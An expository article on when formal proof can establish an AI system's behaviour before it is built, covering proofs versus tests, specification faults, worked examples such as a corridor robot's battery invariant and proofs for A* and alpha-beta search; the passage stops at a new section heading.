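# When formal proof can show how an AI system will behave before it is built

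## What a proof about an AI system claims, and how it differs from a test

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computing system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to digital hardware, compilers and operating system kernels. A successful proof covers every case within the scope of the claim, including cases nobody has tried, and for some systems a person can write the proof before any code exists. In testing, which is more common, an engineer runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Both methods are older than present-day machine learning and are harder to apply to it, because a learning system's behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from instructions someone wrote.

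The *application domain* of such a claim is the set of all inputs or situations it covers. A *property* is a condition on behaviour that is precise enough that the system either meets it or violates it in each case. "The lift behaves sensibly" is too vague to be a property. "The lift never moves while its doors are open" comes close, if we specify how wide a gap counts as open.

### Four objects a proof can be about

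The sentence about the lift can be a claim about any of four objects, and a proof about one does not automatically hold for another.

The *design* is the decision rule before anyone codes it or trains anything. For the lift, the rule might be that the motor starts only if the door sensor reads "closed", and the doors stay locked while the motor runs. In the design, reading the sensor and starting the motor happen at the same instant, and the property can be proved in a line or two.

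The *program* is the code that should carry out the design. Suppose it reads the sensor, spends half a second updating the floor display, and then starts the motor. If a passenger presses the door button during that half second, the lift will move with its doors open. The proof about the design is still correct, but it concerned a rule that did not include this delay.

Now suppose the manufacturer replaces the door sensor with a camera and a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which in this case are set by training on labelled pictures. The *trained model* is the network together with those weights. Even if the code that evaluates the network has been proved free of errors, the trained model may classify a half-open door behind a large suitcase as closed. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues,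 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, points out that most inputs to a learned component run through the same lines of code. Testing every line therefore also reveals little about what the component will do.

The *deployed system* is the program or trained model running on real hardware in real surroundings. Somebody may have rounded its weights to fit a cheaper chip, or dust may have settled on its camera lens. Delseny and colleagues ask anyone who verifies a model before implementation to show that the results still hold afterwards, and they give the change from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers as a case to check. More generally, according to *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026), a proof about a mathematical model of a system applies to the deployed system only if the deployed system can do nothing that the model cannot. Somebody has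 to check this condition by comparing the model with the physical system, because a derivation cannot establish it.

### One counterexample, and any number of passed tests

Write $D$ for the application domain and $P$ for the property. The claim then has the form

$$\forall x \in D:\ P \text{ holds of the system's behaviour on } x,$$

where $\forall$ stands for "for every". A single input in $D$ on which $P$ fails makes the whole claim false. Passed tests do not have the opposite effect, as an old example from arithmetic makes plain. Take the formula $n^2 + n + 41$, let $D$ be the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and let the claim be that the result is always a prime number. For $n = 0$ the result is 41, for $n = 1$ it is 43, for $n = 2$ it is 47, all of them prime, and the run continues without a failure up to $n = 39$. Then $n = 40$ gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who had stopped after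 forty passed tests would have had a spotless record in support of a false claim.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception that Dijkstra himself allowed. If a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. Narrowing the claim can make this method practical. Nobody can test a calendar function on all dates, but a computer can quickly test it on the roughly 7.3 million dates within 10,000 years of today.

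Tests amount to a proof only when the list of tests is complete and someone knows that it is. Kang and Kim draw the line here too. They count a check of every state a machine can reach as a proof, because the person who runs it knows that no state is missing. In principle this works for any real computer, since a machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, but in practice $n$ runs to billions and nobody could finish the check. The lift, with ten floors, two door positions and three motor states (up, down, stopped), has only 60 combinations, and an engineer can easily check them all. But a small grey picture from the camera, 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades each, can take $256^{10{,}000}$ different values, a number of more than 24,000 digits, so any feasible set of test pictures covers only a tiny fraction of them.

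Tests can support statistical claims, which are enough for many purposes. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. But very demanding targets can require an impractical amount of testing. Delseny and colleagues cite the rule that a large airliner may not lose a function such as flight control more often than once in a billion flight hours. By the $3/n$ formula, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The inference also holds only if test conditions resemble those in service, which is hard to guarantee for anything that moves among people.

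### Why an exploit is a witness and safety has none

Logicians call a statement of the form "there exists a $w$ that passes a certain check" $\Sigma_1$ (read "sigma one"), provided that a program can carry out the check for any given $w$ in finite time. A statement of the form "every $w$ passes such a check" is $\Pi_1$ ("pi one"). The letters come from an older notation that treated "there exists" as a kind of sum and "for all" as a kind of product. The 1 means that all the unbounded quantifiers are of one kind. A claim such as "there is an $x$ such that for all $s$ ..." mixes the two kinds and belongs one level higher.

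A system that runs indefinitely needs a small device to fit this scheme, since no one can watch it for ever. Kang and Kim add a step count. Let $\mathrm{Viol}(x, s)$ mean that the system, started on input $x$ and run for $s$ steps, has violated the property. Anyone can settle a single instance by running the system for $s$ steps and looking. The two opposing claims are then

$$\text{unsafe: } \exists x\, \exists s\ \mathrm{Viol}(x, s) \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } \forall x\, \forall s\ \neg\mathrm{Viol}(x, s),$$

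where $\exists$ stands for "there exists", $\neg$ for "not", and $x$ ranges over the application domain. This works for properties of the type "a certain bad thing never happens", which computer scientists call safety properties. It does not fit a promise that the lift will eventually arrive. However long a passenger has waited, the lift may still come, so no finite stretch of waiting refutes the promise.

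The claim "unsafe" is $\Sigma_1$, so one pair $(x, s)$, called a witness, is enough to prove it. In computer security, an exploit is a program or input that makes a system do something it must never do, and it is such a witness. Whether the attacker found it by skill, by luck or by trying inputs at random, anyone can run it again and see the violation. "This theorem has a proof" is also a $\Sigma_1$ statement, and a finished proof is its witness. A verifier, here a program that checks each line of a proof against fixed rules, can confirm the proof without knowing how the mathematician found it.

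Safety is a $\Pi_1$ claim, meaning that it covers every pair $(x, s)$, so no single run can prove it. A run without a violation settles only one pair. A long series of failed attacks doesn't prove safety either, because an exploit may exist that the attackers have not yet found. Kang and Kim observe that a failed search has very different consequences for a mathematician and a defender. A mathematician who fails to find a proof has lost the time spent searching, whereas a defender whose testers find no exploit goes on relying on the system and suffers the consequences later if one exists.

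Although no run can establish that a system is safe, a proof can. The statement "there is a proof that the system is safe" is $\Sigma_1$, so it has a finite witness, namely the proof. A verifier can check the proof in finite time, even though it settles a claim about unlimited cases.

The formula from before shows most easily how a finite text can do that. For every $n$, the number $n^2 + n + 41$ is odd. Since $n^2 + n$ equals $n(n+1)$, it is the product of two neighbouring whole numbers. One of them is even, so the product is even, and an even number plus 41 is odd. The argument covers $n = 40$, where the claim about primes failed, and numbers too long for anyone to write out. It covers them all without checking each one because it uses only a feature they share. Proofs about systems work the same way. They start from the rule or the code, which is the same for every input. For a system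 that runs step by step, they usually rest on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Some safe systems have no such proof in a given theory, and no general method sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

### Proof before construction and proof afterwards

A proof can come early or late in the life of a system, and Dijkstra wanted it early. According to a post by egdaylight, Dijkstra refused to treat a program as a black box to be judged from outside, and proposed choosing its internal structure so that it would be correct from the start. The programmer then had to work out which structures make that possible.

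For machine learning, Delseny and colleagues distinguish *a priori* from *a posteriori* provability. A property is provable a priori, or by design, if the engineer can translate it into a constraint on the design. The engineer must then show that any system satisfying the constraint has the property, and that the actual system satisfies the constraint. One of their examples is the monotonic network, whose output can never fall when a chosen input rises. If a braking system must never assume a shorter stopping distance at a higher speed, an engineer can guarantee this through the network's architecture before the training data are available. A property is provable a posteriori if a verifier can establish it on the trained model, with the weights fixed.

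A guarantee by design survives retraining, since every set of weights that respects the constraint has the property. A check on finished weights holds only for those weights, so it no longer applies after the next update. However, engineers can attempt such a check for properties that nobody knows how to turn into a design constraint, such as recognising an open door, and most of what people want from a learned component is of this kind. Delseny and colleagues want developers to study a priori properties at the start of a project, while they are still describing how and where the system will operate, because it is largely too late once the architecture is set. Kang and Kim go further for systems that contain AI agents, meaning models that act on their own. They argue that developers should build such systems so that a proof of safety exists before deployment, instead of building first and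 looking for a proof later, a search that will fail if the system is unsafe.

### Proof among other kinds of evidence

Outside mathematics, a proof is usually used with other evidence. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, developers present a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Formal verification is one of the seven families of evidence it lists for AI systems. The others are tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons with people or other systems, numerical risk models, structured expert judgement, operating records such as logs and incident reports, and analysis of a network's internal mechanisms.

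These kinds of evidence concern different things, so one cannot simply rank them. Five years of fault logs from working lifts describe the deployed system, including its dust and worn brakes, but cover only what happened in that period. A proof of the control rule covers every sequence of button presses but leaves out the brakes. Lee and colleagues describe the corresponding difference in reasoning. An argument from tests generalises from observed cases, so it depends on how representative they are and cannot guarantee future behaviour, whereas a deductive argument gives certainty as long as its premises hold. Their example is that a system without any external network access cannot send confidential data out. The deduction is valid, so the remaining risk is that the premise is false, which an engineer has to check by inspecting cables and configuration files. Lee and colleagues judge formal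 evidence partly by whether the verified model matches the built system.

Proofs are less common than tests. Lee and colleagues classify about forty of the 112 works they reviewed as explicitly using tests or other observed behaviour, and fourteen as explicitly using formal methods. An older survey, *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), found a more even split between tests and proofs among 48 "ethical machines", which are programs and robots that apply moral rules or judgements to their own choices or to cases put to them. More than half had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples. The rest were divided about equally between the two.

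Proofs are this common in the survey because eight of the ten machines that came with one work by logical reasoning alone, from rules that their designers wrote out. The design of such a machine fixes nearly all of its behaviour, so a proof from the design can cover nearly all of it. Only about a tenth of the surveyed papers relied purely on learning. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that every proof of this kind presupposes a specification, a formal statement of what the machine should do, that is correct and widely accepted. Even if a verifier confirms that a care robot follows its rules in every possible case, the rules may permit something that no nurse would do.

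## Writing down the domain, the property and the assumptions

Before anyone can prove that a system behaves well, somebody has to write down what that means in a form a verifier can process. This usually starts with a wish in ordinary language. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives the example that a computer-controlled house should evacuate whenever there is a fire. Dennis and Fisher tried to formalise this wish, but their attempt went wrong.

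### From a wish to a formula

The engineer begins with the inputs. The house's controller can detect a fire only through the signal of a smoke detector. Let $a = 1$ mean that the detector is sounding and $d = 1$ that there is daylight. The application domain is the set of all four combinations of $a$ and $d$. A proof over these four cases does not cover other features of real houses, such as locked doors and power cuts, unless the engineer adds variables for them.

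The property needs a yes-or-no answer in each case, and "evacuate" does not give one yet. It could mean that the controller announces an evacuation, or that everybody gets out, which depends on the residents as much as on the controller. If $E(a,d) = 1$ stands for "the controller announces an evacuation", the narrower reading becomes

$$\forall (a,d) \in \{0,1\}^2:\ a = 1 \Rightarrow E(a,d) = 1,$$

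where $\Rightarrow$ stands for "if ..., then". This formula concerns the detector, however, and the wish concerned fire. To connect the two, the engineer has to assume that the detector sounds in every fire. Anyone who wants to conclude that the residents get out must also assume that they hear the announcement and can open the door.

Most specifications have the form $\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives for neural networks. Here $f$ is the network, the *precondition* $P$ defines which inputs the claim applies to, and the *postcondition* $Q$ is what must be true of the output for those inputs. Assumptions about the system's surroundings act as further preconditions.

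Each added assumption makes the proof easier but the result less useful, because the proof doesn't cover cases where the assumption fails. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) therefore look for the weakest assumptions that still allow the proof, and want the system to monitor them while it runs. They concede that an assumption the system can monitor may have to be stronger than the proof requires. Assuming too little leads to false alarms. If a model of road traffic lets the other cars do anything, a verifier will report collisions that no real driver would cause, and Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these reports that verification becomes useless.

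A short requirement can depend on many assumptions. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an automated braking system in which a trained network detects pedestrians and a conventional controller brakes when the network reports one within a set distance. Whether the system protects pedestrians depends on the light, the weather, and the pedestrian's size and clothing. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends writing such conditions, including camera wear, into the requirement.

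Translating requirements into logic takes time even with good tools. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports a trial of FRET, a tool that turns structured English into formulas, on an aircraft perception system. The system has flags for faulty sensors and for data unlike its training data, so a requirement can state what should happen when an assumption fails. The researchers needed about 30 hours of discussion over several months to confirm that the formulas meant what the industrial partner intended, even though the partner already knew formal logic.

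### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher's house did not have a direct rule about fires. It chose its actions by the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. In their version, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
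3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

The developers gave each consequence a number for how good or bad it is. Having the lights on got −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe got +10. They also wrote down how one thing leads to another:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{can see} &:= \text{lights on} \lor \text{daylight}\\
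\text{people leave} &:= \text{evacuation attempt} \land \text{can see}\\
\text{people safe} &:= \text{people leave} \lor \neg\,\text{danger}
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\lor$ stands for "or" and $\land$ for "and". One event counts as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

Suppose a fire breaks out at night. Doing nothing scores 0, and so does attempting an evacuation in the dark, because nobody can see to leave. Switching on the lights without evacuating scores −1. Doing both scores 10 − 1 = 9, so it is the only option that meets the fifth condition, which requires a positive total. But nobody can get out without the lights, so a bad consequence (−1) is the means to a good one (+10). The fourth condition forbids this, so the house does not evacuate.

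Each line of the model looks harmless, and the developers had missed the problem. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that an ethical system still needs verification after the people affected have approved its values. Those people could have read and agreed with every line without foreseeing the result. The simplified model in the paper also lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on, and at −1 this breaks the second condition too.

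The developers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The −1 then belongs to the electricity use, which does not help anybody to see, so the evacuation becomes permissible. The lights and the electricity used are the same as before, so the verdict depends on how finely the modeller divides up the consequences, and the principle gives no guidance on that.

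### Following the rules and having the right rules

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of provable property for such a system. One is that the reasoning mechanism follows its stated rules. They tested this on a robot that may step in when a person walks towards a danger, and ranks its tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics (protect humans, obey them, protect yourself, in that order). For each pair of tasks, a law can favour either task or neither. A model checker, a program that examines every reachable state of a finite model, checked the combinations for two and for three tasks. It confirmed, for example, that the robot chose a task violating the third law only if every alternative violated the first or second. The proof did not cover whether these are good laws for a robot.

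The other kind of property is that the rules give the right action in chosen scenarios. The example is an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its orders are to avoid harm to people above all, then to animals, itself and property. It may have up to four landing sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft used the road only when the empty field was unavailable.

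"Evacuate whenever there is a fire" is of this second kind, and the house fails it at night. A proof of the first kind would not have revealed the fault, because the reasoner applied the principle of double effect exactly as written. The scenario check is also limited, because somebody has to think of the scenario and people have to agree on the right action, which they do not for many of the dilemmas philosophers discuss.

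It is also unclear who should supply the answers. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) lists regulators, designers and users as possible sources of ethical requirements. According to the paper, these requirements could be formal rules, example scenarios or statistical limits over a large set of test cases, and no single method has emerged.

### A wish with an undefined term

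Some wishes never become formulas. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that "does not mislead the user". A first attempt might require that any new belief the user takes from a conversation $x$ is true:

$$\forall x\, \forall \varphi:\ \mathrm{NewBelief}(x, \varphi) \Rightarrow \varphi \text{ is true},$$

where $\varphi$ ranges over statements. The conversation is a string of characters, so it causes no difficulty. The truth of $\varphi$ is often hard to establish, but for some statements, such as a bank balance, one can look it up. The term without a definition is $\mathrm{NewBelief}$, which would have to tell us, for any text, what the person reading it comes to believe. Two customers can read the same sentence about a loan and come away with opposite ideas of what it costs.

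Research on deception has found ways to avoid some difficult terms, such as intention, but not belief. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. This avoids the question of whether the system intends anything. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets intentions aside but still relies on the receiver's incorrect beliefs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines belief formally, through behaviour. An agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\varphi$ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that $\varphi$ is false.

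That definition works in a small game whose designer has listed every variable and every possible decision. Applying it to a chatbot would require a model of what each user would have done after observing something else. A user who reads a false claim about the Roman army and closes the window has made no decision that depends on the claim, so by this definition the user has no belief about it.

In practice, companies state such wishes in prose. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its AI model Claude should behave, asks the model to avoid deceptive actions. Anthropic says firm rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but it keeps them for a few high-stakes cases because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Auditors can still score how well a model follows prose instructions. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for 16 models, and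 the highest average score was 84 per cent, for a Claude model on an earlier constitution. If the company wants a proof, it has to specify a narrower property, for example that the chatbot never states a balance that differs from the one in the bank's ledger.

### Faults that a successful proof can hide

Like the rules of the care robot, a specification can be met in every case and still be faulty. Suppose the engineer adds a backup rule to the house: if there is a fire and the detector is silent, call the fire brigade. The assumptions already state that the detector sounds in every fire. With $A$ for the assumptions and $P$ for the precondition of the new rule,

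$$\neg \exists x \in D:\ A(x) \wedge P(x),$$

so the rule never applies. Logic counts an "if ..., then" statement as true when its first half is never met, and the verifier will accept the rule even if the house has no telephone. Such a specification is *vacuous*. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with an efficient way to detect the problem, published in 2001. For simple specifications it is enough to ask the verifier for one case that satisfies both $A$ and $P$.

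A postcondition can also be empty. If it consists only of the word "true", every output satisfies it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) detects this by altering correct outputs and counting how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. An empty postcondition rejects none, so it scores zero.

A specification can also restate the program. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 as its provisional answer and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number. For the list −3, −5 it returns 0, which is wrong. If the engineer copies the specification from the code ("start with 0 and keep the larger number at each step"), the claim amounts to

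$$\forall x:\ f(x) = f(x),$$

and the faulty program passes. *AuXSpec* (2026) offers a simple test for this. Cover the part of the formula that computes the answer, and ask whether one could still tell a correct result from a wrong one. Here one could not. A better specification states that the result $r$ is in the list $L$ and that nothing in the list is larger:

$$r \in L \ \wedge\ \forall z \in L:\ z \leq r.$$

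The program fails this on the list −3, −5, because it returns 0, which is not in the list. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) likewise argues that a specification should follow the requirement and take only technical context, such as variable names, from the code. If a program known to be faulty meets the specification, the specification is either too weak or repeats the fault.

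The hardest fault to find is a specification that the program really does satisfy but that does not express the wish. With $W(x,y)$ for "output $y$ is what we wanted for input $x$", this means

$$\exists x\, \exists y:\ Q(x,y) \wedge \neg W(x,y).$$

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a language model that had to specify pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. The model wrote that the two numbers must not both be even. Every correct pair meets this condition, but so does (3, 6), so a program that returned (3, 6) could still pass verification.

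Notation can cause the same fault. In some proof languages, subtraction on whole numbers stops at zero, so 20 − 35 = 0. If an engineer writes "the gap minus the stopping distance is at least 0", every car satisfies the property, including one 20 metres from a wall that needs 35 metres to stop. *AuXSpec* bans this kind of subtraction from its specifications.

A verifier can't compare $Q$ with $W$ while $W$ exists only in somebody's head, but a program can find cases for a person to judge. *DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs satisfy it but return different outputs for the same valid input. A person can then decide whether both outputs are acceptable. Often they are, as when two route planners return different but equally short routes.

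*DafnyCert* cites a study that found such faults in the specifications of three formally verified distributed systems. Specifications written by language models have similar faults. In *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), Claude 4.5's first attempts at postconditions scored 0.81 for correctness but only 0.28 for completeness, even with added guidance on the specification language.

### The missing definition of a pedestrian

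For the smoke detector, the precondition was a single bit. For a camera, the engineer would like to write that the network detects every pedestrian in every image. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, show how far this gets:

$$\forall x \in\ ?,\quad \Phi?\,(f(x)).$$

The first question mark stands for the domain. Any grid of pixels is an image, but few grids show anything a car could meet, and nobody can describe which ones do. The second stands for the property $\Phi$. To state that the network found all the pedestrians, the formula must determine from the pixels where they are. Anyone who had a correct formula for this would already have solved the problem they wanted the network to solve. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) makes the same point about telling dogs from cats. The difficulty comes from the images, not from neural networks as such. In aircraft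 collision avoidance, the inputs are numbers with a known meaning, such as the position of the other aircraft, so engineers can write constraints on them directly.

Breaking the concept of a pedestrian into an arrangement of head, torso, arms and legs does not help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that nobody can specify a leg in pixels either.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose to use the simulators on which manufacturers train and test their networks. A simulator $g$ takes a list of settings $s$, which includes the number and positions of the pedestrians, and draws the image $g(s)$. The claim becomes

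$$\forall s \in S:\ \Phi(s, f(g(s))),$$

and each case has a definite answer because $s$ already contains it. The proof then covers every image the simulator can draw. But "pedestrian" now means whatever the simulator draws as one, and if it cannot draw a man carrying a mattress, the proof does not cover him.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a concept by example. A trained network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the concept applies if this list is close enough to that of a reference image. In one case, a robot arm counts as not holding an object while the distance between the two lists stays within 0.409. Over four moments the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.427, and at the fourth the monitor reports that the arm has grasped the object. This method always gives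 a definite answer, but the definition depends on another trained network, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that closeness between such lists need not match the distinction the engineer cares about.

Seshia and colleagues would specify the behavior of the whole car rather than the detector, since they think a formal specification may be impossible for some perception-like tasks. For example, the specification could require the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, which is much easier to write down. The proof will still need some assumption about how well the sensors and the network measure that distance.

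An engineer can also settle for partial properties, which need no definition of a pedestrian. Let $b(r)$ be the braking force that a component requests when it receives the distance $r$ to the nearest obstacle. The force should never exceed what the brakes can deliver, and a closer obstacle should never lead to weaker braking:

$$0 \leq b(r) \leq b_{\max}, \qquad r \leq r' \Rightarrow b(r) \geq b(r').$$

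One can also forbid particular outputs, such as a command to accelerate while the driver is pressing the brake. For image classifiers, Bollig mentions robustness, meaning that a small change in a picture does not completely change the answer. For networks that decide on loans or jobs, one can require that sensitive features of the applicant have no influence.

Such properties are worth proving because each one rules out a kind of failure over the whole domain, but they don't show that the system can detect pedestrians. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust, so the engineer still has to test how many pedestrians it finds.

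## Proving a property from the design alone

An engineer can state exact properties of distances and battery levels because they are numbers, whereas nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. If the design also specifies how these numbers change, the engineer can prove such a property before anyone writes code. A robot in a corridor is simple enough for a complete proof of this kind.

### A robot that never runs flat away from its charger

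The corridor is a row of cells with a charger at one end. Let $d$ be the robot's distance from the charger in cells and $b$ the charge in its battery. At each step the robot receives one of three requests: move one cell outward, wait, or go home. Its design is the following rule:

- On a request to move outward, it does so only if $b \geq d+2$.
- On a request to wait, it waits only if $b \geq d+1$.
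- Otherwise it goes one cell towards the charger. If it is already there, it recharges to its full capacity $C$.

Every move or wait uses one unit of charge. At the far wall, the robot waits if told to move outward.

The battery must never be empty while the robot is away from the charger, or in symbols, $d \geq 1 \Rightarrow b \geq 1$. One might try to show that every step preserves this condition, but that doesn't work. A robot at $d = 2$ with $b = 1$ satisfies the condition, and one step later it stands at $d = 1$ with $b = 0$. The rule never actually leads to $d = 2$, $b = 1$, but the condition alone does not exclude it. The engineer therefore has to prove something stronger, namely that the robot always has enough charge to get home:

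$$b \geq d.$$

The robot starts at the charger with a full battery, so $d = 0$ and $b = C \geq 0$, and the condition holds. We now assume the condition holds before some step and check every action the robot can take in that step.

- *It moves outward.* It does this only if $b \geq d+2$. The new distance is $d+1$ and the new charge is $b-1$, and $b-1 \geq d+1$.
- *It waits.* It does this only if $b \geq d+1$. The distance stays the same, and $b-1 \geq d$.
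- *It moves towards the charger.* Then $d \geq 1$, so $b \geq 1$ and there is enough charge for the step. The new distance is $d-1$ and the new charge is $b-1$. Since $b \geq d$, also $b-1 \geq d-1$.
- *It recharges.* Then $d = 0$ and $b = C \geq 0$.

These four cases are the only ones, so $b \geq d$ is an invariant. Away from the charger, $d$ is at least 1, so $b$ is also at least 1. The proof covers every corridor and every sequence of requests, however long, because it doesn't depend on the corridor's length or the order of the requests. It doesn't show that the robot is useful, since a robot with a capacity of 1 never leaves the charger and still satisfies the property.

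To get the same assurance from test runs, a tester would have to try sequences of requests. With three kinds of request, there are $3^{20} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$ sequences of length 20. Running them all at a thousand per second would take about 40 days, and the result would cover only the first twenty requests for one battery and one corridor.

The proof assumes that each step uses one unit of charge. Suppose the wheels sometimes slip on a wet floor, so that a step uses two. A robot with a capacity of 10 moves one cell outward and then waits eight times, as the rule permits, which leaves it at $d = 1$ with $b = 1$. It now heads home regardless of the request. If the wheels slip on this step, the robot needs two units but has only one, so it stops short of the charger. The proof fails for this step because $b \geq d$ does not imply $b - 2 \geq d - 1$.

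If the charge used by a step has a known limit, the engineer can repair the design. For a limit of 2 units, the invariant becomes $b \geq 2d$, and the robot moves outward only if $b \geq 2d+4$ and waits only if $b \geq 2d+2$. The same four cases then prove the new invariant. The new rule shortens the robot's range: with 10 units of charge, it can get at most three cells from the charger, compared with five under the old rule. If a step can use any amount of charge, no threshold is high enough to guarantee that the robot can return.

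### What made the proof possible

The proof starts from an explicit decision rule. If the rule were "move outward if the battery looks sufficient", the engineer would have no inequality to work with. The engineer would have the same problem if a trained network chose the moves, because nobody can read a condition like $b \geq d+2$ off its weights.

Each action also has a fixed meaning. A move towards the charger always lowers $d$ by 1, which would be false in a building where the route to the charger can lead into a dead end. The domain is infinite because the requests can go on forever. Induction still covers it, since each state follows from the previous one in one of four ways. For a finite domain, one could instead check every case.

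The property has to use the same terms as the design. "Never flat away from the charger" needs only $b$ and $d$. Requiring the robot to stay out of a nurse's way would need a variable for the nurse, which the design doesn't have. Finally, the assumptions about the surroundings must hold. The wet floor breaks one of them, and a faulty battery gauge or a bug in the code could also break one.

Charisi and colleagues describe similar conditions for machines that apply explicit ethical rules. Such methods suit limited domains in which the designers can predict the context of each decision. The designers choose the ethical theory before they build the system and keep it fixed during use, so they can verify the system beforehand. They can leave some settings to the customer and verify that these do not violate a more general principle. The robot's capacity $C$ is such a setting, because the proof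 holds for every value of $C$. But the designers must write any common sense the machine needs into its rules. The more expressive the language they use, the more computation it takes to work out what follows from the rules.

### Two results from classical AI

Some of the best-known algorithms in AI have proofs that satisfy these conditions. A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, finds routes on a map of places joined by roads, where each road has a length. For every place $n$ it has reached, it stores $g(n)$, the length of the shortest route to $n$ found so far, and adds $h(n)$, an estimate of the distance from $n$ to the goal. It keeps a list of places to explore, repeatedly takes off the one with the lowest $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$, and puts that place's neighbours on the list. If it later finds a shorter route to a place, it puts that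 place on the list again with the new length. The search ends when A* takes the goal off the list.

The theorem concerns finite maps without negative costs or estimates. If $h(n)$ never exceeds the true remaining cost $h^*(n)$, the route that A* returns is a cheapest one. To prove this, let $K$ be the cost of a cheapest route, and suppose that A* is about to take the goal off the list at a higher cost. At the goal no cost remains, so the estimate is 0 and $f(\text{goal}) > K$. Now follow a cheapest route from the start until you come to the first place $n$ that A* has not yet taken off the list at its lowest possible cost. There must be one, because A* has not taken off the goal at cost $K$. A* did take off the place before $n$ at its lowest cost, and at that moment it found the cheapest way to $n$ as well. (If $n$ is the start, it was on the list from the beginning.) So $n$ is on the list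 with

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n) \leq g(n) + h^*(n) = K < f(\text{goal}).$$

A* would therefore take $n$ before the goal, which contradicts the supposition.

The estimate has the same role in this proof as the cost of a step had for the robot. A satnav looking for the fastest route might estimate the remaining time as the straight-line distance divided by 50 kilometres an hour. If part of the journey is by motorway, this estimate can exceed the true time, and A* may return a route that is not the fastest. If the satnav instead divides by the highest speed on the map, the estimate is never too high, because no road is shorter than a straight line.

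Alpha-beta search is an algorithm for two-player games such as chess. The *minimax value* of a position is the score the first player can secure if both sides play perfectly. One can compute it by working backwards from the end of the game, taking the highest available score whenever it is the first player's turn and the lowest whenever it is the opponent's. Alpha-beta arrives at the same value while skipping many positions. For example, suppose the first player has already found a move worth 5 and is considering another, to which the opponent has a reply worth 3. Let $x$ be the lowest score among the opponent's remaining replies. Then

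$$\max(5,\ \min(3, x)) = 5 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

since $\min(3, x)$ is never more than 3. The algorithm can ignore the remaining replies, even if millions of positions lie behind them.

The full proof is by induction on the number of moves left. At every position the algorithm keeps two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first player has already secured at least $\alpha$ by choices elsewhere in the game, and the opponent can already hold the first player to $\beta$. The proof shows that the algorithm returns the exact minimax value if that value lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and otherwise returns a number on the same side of the interval as that value. This is true at the end of the game because the algorithm returns the score itself. If it is true for all positions with fewer moves left, it is true for the current one too, because the algorithm combines their values as minimax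 does and stops early only when the remaining moves cannot bring the value back inside the interval. At the first position, $\alpha$ is $-\infty$ and $\beta$ is $+\infty$, so the result is exact.

Chess programs cannot follow most games to the end. They stop after a certain number of moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are. The theorem still applies, but it guarantees the minimax value of these estimates, so the program can choose a losing move if they are poor.

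### Rules as axioms

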